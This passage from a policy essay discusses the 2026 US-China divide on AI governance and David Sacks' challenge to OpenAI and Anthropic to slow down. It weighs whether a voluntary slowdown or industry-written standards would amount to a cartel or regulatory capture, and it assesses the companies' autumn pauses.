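Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concluded that the gap between the United States and China was growing. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 countries met with the heads of frontier AI companies in France, and the United Nations invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The two governments could still agree on something narrow, as rivals have done over nuclear weapons, but a limit on the pace of research would be much harder to verify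 than a limit on the number of missiles.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

On September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

It is reasonable to suspect that an agreement to slow down would work like a cartel, even if the companies say its purpose is safety. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. The companies would also spend less on research while continuing to sell the models they have, and Loury's patent-race model suggests that this could raise their combined profits, which is the aim of a cartel.

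Leading companies can also protect themselves through standards. If Congress turned the Accord into law, companies that had not helped write its standards would also have to meet them. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026) examines that proposal provision by provision for Congress in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

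A voluntary slowdown is harder to explain as leading companies protecting their position, because it leaves companies outside the agreement free to catch up. The leaders would benefit most from a rule that was cheap for them and expensive for newcomers, such as an audit with a high fixed cost, and least from a limit that applied only to the most capable models.

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work that autumn. OpenAI's September halt followed a security failure, so it has little bearing on Sacks's challenge. Anthropic's postponed training run is a better answer, since no accident forced it and no law required its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay on its own and made no agreement with OpenAI, Google or xAI to match it.
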